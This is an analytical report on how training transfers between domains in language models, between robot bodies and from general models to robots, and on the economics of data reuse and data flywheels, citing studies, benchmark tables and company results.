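Other studies mostly find mild effects. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or slightly improved general reasoning and coding in two small Qwen models. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation, but reports only limited gains outside mathematics.

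### New skill or better access to an old one

A higher score in a field the model wasn't trained on doesn't always mean it has learned something about that field. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one of four fields at a time and tested it in all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
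|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training improved the model's performance in mathematics, and logic problems helped nearly as much as mathematics problems did. But its performance on logic and on puzzles improved much more from training on the same kind of problem than from any other training. Yang and colleagues suspect that pre-training had included a great deal of mathematics, so practice at any kind of reasoning helped the model use what it had already learned. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, draws the same conclusion about mathematics, code and science, and finds little transfer where pre-training data was scarce.

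Some of the gains may come merely from learning the answer format. GPQA gives four options per question, so guessing should score about 25 percent, but the model started at around 10, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 percent, which is still below chance and therefore poor evidence of better scientific reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes the same problem in another model, which first scored 13 percent on MATH500, largely because it ignored the answer template. Imitation training on other material raised its score to 55 percent, partly by teaching it the format. Reinforcement learning then added another 10 points, which are better evidence of transfer.

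Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence of transfer in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They gave a model with 7 billion weights further training on puzzles alone, with no mathematics problems, and raised its ceiling on hard olympiad mathematics from 16 to 36 percent. The model could already follow instructions before this training, so the gain is less likely to come from learning the answer format.

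Giving a model many attempts at each problem is another way to tell whether training added new skills or improved access to existing ones. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 percent, according to Cheng and colleagues. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90 percent at least once and the trained model only 83 percent. Training had made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but it no longer solved a few others. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent.

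If reinforcement learning mostly helps models use what they learned in pre-training, easy transfer will eventually run out unless developers also expand what models learn in pre-training. The planning result suggests that reinforcement learning does more than this.

### When learning one task damages another

The order of training can matter as much as its content. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38.3 percent on GPQA, but 25.4 percent after further training on mathematics. When mathematics came first, it scored 40.8 percent. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic left the model at 27.0 percent in science and 63.8 percent in logic. Mixing all three from the start avoided much of the damage, with scores of 40.0 and 95.4 percent.

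Forgetting is a particular problem for agents, which take many actions in a row. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in one simulated environment at a time. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, raised the model's success rate on that puzzle by 36 percentage points. But its success rate fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent in a simulated web shop and from 25.8 to 20.5 percent on household tasks.

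Similarity between tasks poorly predicted how much training on one would harm performance on the other. A simulated laboratory requires much the same work as the household environment, such as finding and handling objects. Yet training in the household cut success in the laboratory from 18.0 to 10.0 percent, while training on Sokoban cut it only to 13.0 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves general ability better in environments that require reading more information and making longer plans, though they compared only four environments.

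Two remedies reduced forgetting of the web-shop task after Sokoban training. Adding irrelevant details to the Sokoban descriptions, which forced the model to pick out what mattered, left web-shop success at 24.8 percent instead of 15.0. Showing the model examples from the web shop before the Sokoban training worked better, with success there falling only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. But this protected only the environments in the examples, and it made forgetting worse in one that the examples left out. A company can plan for this if it knows all its products in advance, but adding one later may require retraining on the old tasks to keep them working.

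### One factor behind many benchmark scores

Leading models tend to improve at many things together, which looks like transfer on a grand scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number per model can account for its scores. Their method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses the equation

score = *S*(slope × (capability − difficulty))

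where *S* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The fit puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score about 23 and 88 percent.

The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation. One combination, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks, captured about half of the variation. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median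 correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Models' scores on two tasks can be correlated without any transfer between the tasks. For example, a developer could release a model each year and buy separate training data for law and chemistry, two skills that we assume don't affect each other. If the models score 30, 50 and 70 percent in both subjects, the correlation is 1. Real models also get more compute each year, and Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different dates raises correlations, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything.

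Epoch AI calls the two explanations the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores. In the contingent world, abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both, so exceptions to the overall pattern are more informative. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the single number predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The analysis also found a weaker second component on which Claude models stood out as strong at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents apparently did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This evidence is limited, since the second component was only borderline significant and the models date from 2025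 or earlier.

Developers' spending also points towards the contingent world. Sunehag notes that in February 2026 the data company Scale AI reported that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved environments for reinforcement learning. Firms would have less reason to buy practice material field by field if training in one field reliably improved performance in the rest, although they might still buy it to gain the last few points in each. If the contingent view is mostly right, broad improvement is input-driven growth, and Epoch AI expects it to continue only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for each area.

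The training experiments are better evidence on this question than the correlations, because the researchers chose what each model was trained on. They suggest an outcome between the two worlds, with real but uneven transfer. However, most of the experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion weights, while the leading laboratories train far larger models on many fields at once. Larger models might well transfer more and forget less, as they did with languages.

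### One model behind several products

A company can use the same weights for a chatbot, a coding assistant, a search tool and an agent that operates a computer. Much of the difference between these products is in the surrounding software. A search tool adds documents to the model's input. A coding assistant lets the model run commands, checks its work against tests and prompts it to try again if they fail. Some companies also offer specialised models, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming, but by late 2025 most leading models were general-purpose.

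When a product does need further training, that training can take little computing. Cheng and colleagues recorded how Qwen's scores rose with hours of chip time. In their fitted curves, Qwen makes half of its eventual gain on AIME 2024 by about 810 hours, and half of its gain on the planning test, which it never practised, by about 1,580. The curves imply roughly 3,500 hours for the whole run, or a little over two days on 64 chips. A low estimate for pre-training a leading model is 10,000 chips running for 30 days, which is 7.2 million hours, or about 2,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a model with 14 billion weights takes much less computing to pre-train than a leading one, but the gap would still be large.

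Adapting an existing model doesn't always save compute. Longpre and colleagues found that whether it is better to fine-tune a multilingual model or train a new one for a single language depends on how much compute is available. In the Python experiments, the advantage of starting from a pre-trained model also shrank as the new dataset grew.

Measuring only chip time also leaves out much of the expense. Agents need somewhere to practise, and Liu and colleagues write that simulated environments are costly to build and sometimes infeasible for companies' private systems. They add that collecting attempts, processing them and retraining takes so much time and compute that developers can include only a limited set of tasks. Training on a mathematics problem requires only a correct answer to check against, but training an agent to handle insurance claims requires a working copy of the claims system,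 realistic cases and a way to check whether the agent handled each one properly.

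## Transfer between cars, robots and human video

Robots need somewhere to practise too, and a physical robot is slower and more expensive to run than a copy of a claims system. Robots also have less data to learn from. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's point that language models could start from text already on the internet, while nobody has a comparable store of camera images paired with the commands that moved a robot. A company that could train its robot on driving data, other companies' robots or videos of people would save a lot of work.

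### Cars and humanoids at Tesla and XPeng

Tesla and Nvidia present the car and the humanoid as two products of the same technology, and part of that claim is plausible. Both machines have to recognise people and objects in camera images, predict how they will move and plan a path around them, using a computer small enough to fit on board. Their controls have much less in common. A car steers, accelerates and brakes, whereas the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, has 29 joints. A car also has to avoid touching things, so even millions of hours of driving contain almost no examples of the contact a robot makes when it uses its hands.

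The robot training that Tesla described to investors in October 2026 makes little use of driving data. Chief executive Elon Musk said that Optimus, the company's humanoid, has no large fleet to collect training data as the cars do, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Tesla therefore has to build many robots and let them practise a wide range of tasks at what it calls the Optimus Academy. Another executive said that training starts with human data and continues with self-play, in which the robot learns from its own attempts in simulation and in the real world. Optimus may still run vision software that Tesla wrote for its cars, but it also needs its own experience.

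So far, Tesla has mostly shown manufacturing. It has started making robots in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million a year, and Musk expects to need at least another year to reach 20,000 a week. He also expects a new chip, AI5, in the robot around April 2027, and a video of Optimus doing things that nobody programmed in advance within a month or two of the call. Since the first prototype, Tesla has seldom shown the robot doing practical tasks. Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the late delivery date to hands, durability and AI, and says XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles. A car programme has less to offer for the hands than for any other part of the robot.

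XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has published an experiment on what its humanoid robot, IRON, learned from people and other robots. The experiment is therefore evidence about transfer between bodies in general, not about transfer from cars.

### What carries over from one body to another

A model's embodiment is the physical body it controls. Domae and colleagues, at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, define the embodiment gap as the gap between what robots can share and what a particular robot needs to act. They arrange what robots can share by how close it is to actual movement.

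| What robots share | Example | Work that often remains on the new robot |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and plans | To clean up a spill, fetch a cloth | Connecting each step to a skill the robot has |
| Perception | Where a cup's handle is | Finding a way to reach and hold it |
| Change in the scene | How the cup should move | Producing that motion and correcting slips |
| Actions and skills | Move the gripper forward slightly | Matching the robot's controls, then managing contact |
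| Body structure | Arm lengths and joints | Adjusting how the gripper presses |

"Lift the cup" means the same thing for every robot, and a model that can find cups in one robot's camera images can probably find them in another's. But a hand with a different number of fingers needs a different grasp. The same command to move slightly forward may also make one robot touch the cup gently and another knock it over, because their controllers respond with different speed and force. Models that predict how a scene will change, often trained on video, transfer partially, since they can show where the cup should go but not how hard to hold it.

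For the survey, three researchers independently sorted 21 groups of methods by what they share and where most of the remaining work lies. All three agreed on what was shared for 16 groups, but on the remaining work for only 10, mostly because they couldn't easily separate matching a robot's controls from managing contact. In the final sorting, safe stopping and recovery was not the main remaining problem for any group. Domae and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem has been neglected rather than solved. They also object to judging robots by success rate alone, because two robots could both succeed 80 percent of the time, one after an afternoon's setup and the other after weeks of recalibration with someone standing by to reset it.

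Robots may learn contact more easily than this suggests. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did both using cameras alone, with more video demonstrations. This is good evidence that robots can learn contact, but little evidence about whether they can learn it from another body, because the designer says the usual method is to have a person operate the robot through the task hundreds of times.

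### Training on other robots

In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project combined datasets from many kinds of robot under common conventions. Early work with such collections suggested that robots could benefit from each other's data, but it was less clear whether they were learning how to move or only getting used to more varied backgrounds and camera angles.

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*. They fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a model that takes in images and an instruction and outputs movements), on 50 demonstrations from the new robot and an equal share of data from other robots. The 50 demonstrations did not cover the exact situations in the test. The team kept the amount of data fixed and changed what it contained. In some mixtures, the other robots' demonstrations had no particular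 connection to the new robot's. In others, two robots had done the same task with the same objects, and software had matched the two recordings moment by moment. The team calls these pairs data analogies.

More varied cameras and scenes raised success by an average of 17 percent, while more varied arms and grippers raised it only from 42 to 44 percent. When the robot's body changed, matched demonstrations did 23 percent better on average than unmatched ones. The team then tested real robots on putting a pen in a cup and a book on a shelf. Replacing 40 percent of the Open X-Embodiment data in the mixture with matched pairs raised success by an average of 22.5 percent according to the paper's abstract, or 25 percent according to its results section.

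Models trained only on one public dataset, BRIDGE, never succeeded on the new robots. Adding matched pairs raised success to 75 percent for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65 percent for stacking blocks in a toy kitchen, and to 50 and 40 percent on a wooden table. These results come from one base model, a fixed number of demonstrations and two buildings. They also depend on two robots that can do the same task in the same place. A car and a humanoid have hardly any tasks in common, so a carmaker would struggle to collect such pairs.

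XPENG Robotics' *Inside Fe0* (2026) describes a model given only three hours of demonstrations on the IRON robot, nearly all of which showed it moving one object into one container. The team added roughly 4,800 hours of human activity and other robots' movements, 1,587 times the length of the IRON demonstrations. Anything IRON could do beyond simple picking and placing had to come from this larger collection or from the underlying pretrained model.

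| Ability tested on the robot | With the large collection | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target among other objects | Pass | Fail |
| Recognising new objects and containers | Pass | Fail |
| Choosing by size or position | Pass for the largest or smallest, unstable for exact positions | Fail |
| Carrying out several steps | Partial success, fragile | Complete failure |
| Making new kinds of movement | Could set objects upright and push, but not follow a surface | Complete failure |

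The large collection helped most with recognising things and least with moving in new ways. The team also measured how far the model's predicted movements were from a human operator's. The full collection reduced this error by about 8 percent overall, but only slightly for new movements. A small share of the collection had made predictions of new movements worse. XPENG Robotics concludes that physical skill requires a different kind of data as well as more of it, because a recording of someone wiping a table doesn't directly show how hard they press. The improvement on the real robot looks larger than the 8 percent figure suggests, but it is hard to judge how large because the team reports verdicts instead of success rates.

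### Learning from human video

Videos from wearable cameras are much easier to collect than robot demonstrations. In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on such videos as if the person were another robot, with hand positions as the actions. They added the most closely related robot data, then tested the robot on versions of four tasks that appeared only in the human videos. Performance roughly doubled on average.

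In one of these tasks, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, and the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. The robot could already pick up an egg, so it mainly had to learn from the videos which egg went where. This fits XPENG Robotics' results, where the goal transfers more easily than the movement.

The benefit grew as the researchers pre-trained the model on larger and more varied sets of robot data. In the egg task, a model fine-tuned without human video stopped improving once pre-training used about 60 percent of the robot data, while a model fine-tuned with human video kept improving. In models with little pre-training, the internal representations of human and robot images were very different. These representations came to overlap as pre-training expanded, even though the pre-training data contained no human video.

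The robot data therefore made another source of data more useful. In economic terms the two are complements, so a company that has already collected a lot of robot data would gain more from each new hour of human video than a newcomer would. This result is also a reason to be careful with small experiments, which might find no transfer simply because the model has not had enough pre-training.

### A large test that found little transfer

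The strongest evidence against easy transfer comes from a simulation study of 29 robots, *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026). The robots were 14 arms, seven four-legged robots, and eight humanoids or other two-legged robots. For each of the 812 ordered pairs, the researchers copied the core of a network trained on one robot into the other robot's network and kept it fixed, while the input and output layers learned from 30 demonstrations. They compared this with an identical network that learned from the same demonstrations without the transferred core.

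The networks with help succeeded 35.4 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent for those without it. Only 5 percent of the robot pairs gained more than 10 percentage points, and the measured physical similarity between two robots did not predict which pairs gained. If that holds for larger models, a company cannot assume that its second robot will benefit just because it resembles the first.

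The study's other experiments found more transfer. With only five demonstrations on the new robot, arms gained 5.4 points from training on a different arm and 12.1 points from training on an identical one. So the method could detect transfer, and some occurred between different bodies when data was scarce. When a network was trained on 28 robots at once and then adapted to the remaining one, arms gained an average of 39 points over starting from scratch, while walking robots gained almost nothing. Walking robots already succeeded about 62 percent of the time from scratch, compared with about 12 percent for arms, so they had less room to improve. The pairwise average is therefore better evidence that one small source helps little than that training cannot transfer between robots.

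As networks trained on more kinds of robot, their success on one unfamiliar arm rose from 57 to 94 percent, but each extra robot also brought extra demonstrations. With the total fixed at 120 demonstrations, networks trained on one robot succeeded 52.1 percent of the time and networks trained on six succeeded 45.9 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that variety helped.

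XPENG Robotics and Physical Intelligence both increased variety and quantity together, so their results cannot show which one mattered. If variety matters, a company with a car, a humanoid and a warehouse robot has an advantage over a single-product rival, which could otherwise catch up by running more of the same robot. Yang, Finn and Sadigh held quantity fixed and also found little benefit from varied bodies alone, but they did find a benefit from matched demonstrations.

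The main reason not to apply the simulation study directly to commercial models is that it used much less data. XPENG Robotics' clips of IRON average 6.1 seconds, so three hours of footage contains about 1,800 clips. Its larger collection has 345 times as many, or roughly 600,000. The simulation study tested at most 120 when it controlled for quantity. Its networks also lacked the pretrained knowledge of images and language that seems to account for much of the transfer in the larger models. According to its limitations section, variety could become useful with far more data.

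### Language models in robot bodies

In 2023, Google showed one way to get such knowledge into a robot. Its researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The result, RT-2, coped fairly well with new situations, but its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second. Google's later robot models follow the same pattern. Google DeepMind (2025) describes two of them as versions of its general Gemini model that it fine-tuned on different datasets, one for planning and one for movement.

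Robot hands were still a weak point in July 2026. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a two-armed robot with simple grippers succeeded in 89.6 percent of precise insertion tasks. A humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in 36 percent of attempts to screw one in and 32 percent of attempts with a dustpan. The tasks differ, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the hands.

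In November, Google DeepMind released the next version, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that its success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent at taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid from the robot maker Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. This was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google disclosed neither the number of trials nor how long the work took. At that success rate, 1,000 tasks a day would still produce 40 failures.

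General-purpose language models can now control robots without a dedicated robot model choosing each movement. According to Williams, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, specified the exact positions a gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models gave only high-level instructions. One user had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. It has also driven a car around a parking lot.

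*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models' control of a simulated Unitree G1. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

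The newest models do better on real robots too. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by others. Soft objects are among the hardest for robots because their shape changes as the robot handles them.

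How a model connects to the robot also affects the result. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to handle movement. When a robot walks well under a language model's direction, much of its balance may come from such a controller.

### Transfer or training on robots

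These results look like transfer from text and code to physical work, and some probably are. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, compares 21 language models' coding scores with their ratings on robot tests. The rank correlation is 0.81, which makes sense because the models control the robots by writing code.

The newest leaders don't fit the pattern, however. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher on Playground's index than its coding scores predict, and 362 points higher than its coding scores and general intelligence together predict. A 400-point lead on the index means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test.

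| Model change | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 → 86 | +317 | 6.2 times |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 → 84 | +70 | 1.5 times |

Gemini improved much more at coding but much less at robot control. Playground believes laboratories have started fine-tuning their leading models for robots, though it concedes that public results cannot confirm this. If it is right, part of the recent progress came from paying for robot training, much as developers pay for practice material in other fields. The general model would still have made that training more productive, but coding skill would not have carried over to robot control by itself.

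Low speed and high cost also limit how much of this skill a company can use in a product. Playground reports that the leading language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use. Williams says that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements and is far too large to run on the robot. Robots may therefore still need a smaller, faster model on board even if a language model does the planning. Costs could fall quickly, since a model that fails less often wastes less time and money on failed attempts.

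### Whether robots give anything back

In all of these experiments, the benefit went to the robot. Yang, Finn and Sadigh tested robots after training on other robots, Physical Intelligence tested them after training on human video, and Artificial Analysis tested what language models could do in a robot's body. None of them tested whether robot data improved a car or a language model, although transfer compounds only if it runs in both directions. Testing this for cars would require training two copies of the same driving model with equal compute, one with robot data and one without. If they drove equally well, the car programme would have gained nothing from the robots.

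Robots could plausibly help improve other products. Handling objects could teach a language model about space and physics in ways that text and images cannot, which might make it better at designing machine parts. Robots in homes and factories would also see people up close, and a car could perhaps use what the robots learn about how people move. But extra training on gripping could make a model worse at driving, much as practice on a box-pushing puzzle made a language model worse at using a web shop.

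So far, the clearest examples run in the other direction, from general models to robots. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a model that was much better at using computers, including 3D design software, and its skill with robots attracted attention afterwards. In Google DeepMind's test of whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour, its general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, compared with 82 percent for Gemini Robotics ER 2, an earlier model specialised for robots. The general model is newer, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, but it suggests that robot makers could gain a lot from progress elsewhere.

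This weakens the carmakers' argument in particular. Recognising objects and following instructions transfer best, and a company can get those abilities from a general model without building cars. Mercedes-Benz has already tried humanoids in its plants, using Apptronik's robot and Google's model. Tesla or XPeng would have an advantage over such rivals only if driving data taught a robot something that general models and human video do not. A direct test would be to train the same humanoid model with and without driving data and compare how well the two versions work.

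## Shared data and the loop from users to better products

A carmaker gives up little by trying its driving data on a humanoid robot, because its cars can keep using the same recordings. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts data, which is non-rival in this sense, with physical equipment. Each firm needs its own buildings and forklifts. If equipment were non-rival, every car worker in the economy could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

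Jones and Tonetti also distinguish data from ideas. An idea, such as a car's driving software, is a set of instructions for making something, and data is an input that helps engineers produce those instructions. Both are non-rival, but data is easier to keep secret because a company can encrypt it, whereas engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Carmakers, for example, keep their driving data private even though the basic methods of machine learning are public.

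A company that shares data across products avoids collecting it twice, but progress compounds only if the products also generate new data that improves them. Companies often describe a loop, sometimes called a data flywheel, in which a better product attracts more users, more users produce more data, and the company uses the data to improve the product again.

### Why the loop usually fades

In many machine-learning tasks, error falls as a power of the amount of data:

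error = *k* ÷ *D*ᵃ

*D* is the amount of data, *k* is a constant and *a* describes how quickly more data reduces error. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. Jones and Tonetti used experiments at Google and Facebook to estimate *a* for image recognition at between 0.033 and 0.143. They also cite values of 0.07 to 0.35 for tasks including speech recognition and translation.

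Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and that a product's quality is the inverse of its error, so 1 percent more data makes the product about 0.1 percent better. Suppose also that a 1 percent better product attracts 2 percent more users, and that each user provides the same amount of data. The three elasticities around the loop are then 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying them gives a loop gain of 0.2, so each improvement leads to another a fifth as large.

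| | Quality | Users | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial improvement | +1.00% | +2.00% | +2.00% |
| First round of feedback | +0.20% | +0.40% | +0.40% |
| Second round | +0.04% | +0.08% | +0.08% |
| All rounds together | +1.25% | +2.50% | +2.50% |

The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the initial improvement, so the loop adds 25 percent and then stops. Jones and Tonetti's model has a multiplier of the same form but a much smaller gain. They guess that data accounts for no more than about 5 percent of the economy, which implies a gain of roughly 0.06 and an amplification of about 6 percent.

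This calculation assumes that only recent data matters. If old data stays useful, the company's stock of data keeps growing even with a fixed number of users, and the product keeps improving. When the improvements also attract users, the elasticities above imply that the stock grows as time to the power 1.25. A tenfold increase in time then makes the product 33 percent better, compared with 26 percent if the number of users stayed fixed. The growth rate still falls over time because the loop's gain is below 1.

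### What would push the gain above 1

With a data exponent of 0.1, a 1 percent better product would have to attract more than 10 percent more users. This could happen for a while if two products are almost equally good and most customers switch to the better one. It could also happen near a threshold. A driverless taxi that is slightly too unreliable for regulators has no passengers, but a small improvement could bring it thousands. Neither effect lasts, because a company that already has most of the customers can't keep adding them at that rate.

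A higher data exponent would also help. At 0.35, the top of the range that Jones and Tonetti cite, the required elasticity of users' response would fall from 10 to just under 3. Each user might also supply more data as the product improves, for example by giving a coding agent whole projects instead of single functions. If 1 percent more users came with 2 percent more data, the gain in the worked example would double to 0.4.

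Returns can be unusually high at the start. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how computer vision performance responds to data, compute and model size. For small and medium systems, the three elasticities nearly always add up to less than 1, so returns diminish even when all three inputs grow together. The exception was a small system that sorted images into 1,000 categories, and its total also fell below 1 once the inputs reached medium size. A company could easily mistake high early returns for a permanent pattern.

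A weak data loop can still contribute to acceleration by adding to other loops. Under the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, if the data loop contributes 0.2, better algorithms and revenue that pays for chips must together contribute more than 0.8 for progress to accelerate.

### More history or more products

Amazon's sales forecasts can be used to test whether data about one product helps forecast sales of another. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) uses the company's records to compare the effect of following each product for longer with the effect of adding more products. In statistical theory, both should have diminishing returns. One part of the forecast error should shrink with the square root of the number of time periods, and another with the square root of the number of products. Going from 25 to 100 weeks of sales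 would then halve the first part, but halving it again would take 400 weeks.

Longer histories improved the forecasts, but adding products made almost no difference. This weakens the case for reuse, because a company that pools data from a car and a robot is adding products without lengthening the history of either.

It may be a poor guide to AI products, though. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) treat forecasting demand as economically distinct from training AI models. They assume that a model's training data keeps its value, and firms can copy the trained model at scale. The language-model experiments also showed transfer between fields that have much less in common than two items in an online shop.

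### What search engines learn from their users

Search engines have a more direct loop. When someone searches and chooses a result, the engine records the choice and can rank that page higher for the next person. Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, studied whether this works better when the engine knows more about the people searching. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches made by roughly 29 million users in July 2010. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top unpaid result.

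Search results improved as more people searched for the same term, with diminishing returns. They improved faster when those people had longer search histories. Among terms that started with a 25 percent success rate and had about 10,000 searches during the month, Schäfer and Sapi found that success rose by about 8 percentage points when users had long histories and by 4.8 points when they had short ones. Their explanation is that a longer history makes it easier to match a person with similar people who searched earlier.

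This suggests a kind of economy of scope that the Amazon study couldn't detect. A company that knows the same person from several services could learn more from each new search than a rival with just as many users. Schäfer and Sapi (2023) warn in a later version, *Complementarities in learning from data*, that researchers who ignore the interaction could underestimate the advantages of scale. However, the study is observational, and people who search often may also search for different things than people who search rarely.

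Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023), in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, had better control over the data. Cliqz, a small German search engine, kept its algorithm fixed for them and answered 5,000 searches using 12 different amounts of its log data, from 0.1 percent to all of it. Human assessors, who didn't know which engine had produced which results, then rated Cliqz's results for 493 of these searches alongside those from Google and Bing.

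Cliqz did about as well as Google on popular searches, and it needed only about 20 percent of its own data to do so. It did much worse than Google on rare searches, and its results on these were still improving when it used all its data. These rare searches each came up only about once a week but together made up 74 percent of traffic. Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm for the smaller datasets, so the experiment may somewhat exaggerate the harm from having less data.

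The biggest company can therefore have a large advantage even if more data on each search brings diminishing returns, because more users also bring more examples of rare searches. AI products probably have a similar long tail of rare requests. People will use a coding assistant on many login pages, but perhaps on very few payroll systems from the 1980s.

Older logs may be less useful. According to Jones and Tonetti, a 2017 study by Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that search engines became less accurate when they kept their logs for less time. An engine with many users can quickly replace what it deletes, so this result doesn't contradict the Cliqz experiment.

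### When learning from customers protects a lead

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that learn in two ways. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from many customers to improve the product for everyone. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one customer through repeated use, as when a coding assistant picks up a company's naming rules. A customer who switches to a rival has to start this adaptation again, so within-user learning can help a firm keep its customers even if it has few.

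The advantage from pooled data depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a market leader has data from 10 million users and a newcomer has data from 1 million. If error falls as a power of the number of users, with an exponent of 0.1, the newcomer's error is 26 percent higher. If the curve goes flat at 1 million users, the leader's extra data doesn't make its product any better. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the advantage also depends on whether one firm learns faster, how much data it has already collected and what customers believe. Customers may choose the leader just because they expect it to keep improving.

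Such a lead is often less secure than companies suggest. Hagiu and Wright note in a companion article to *Data-enabled learning* that learning from data doesn't always create network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. When it does, the effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

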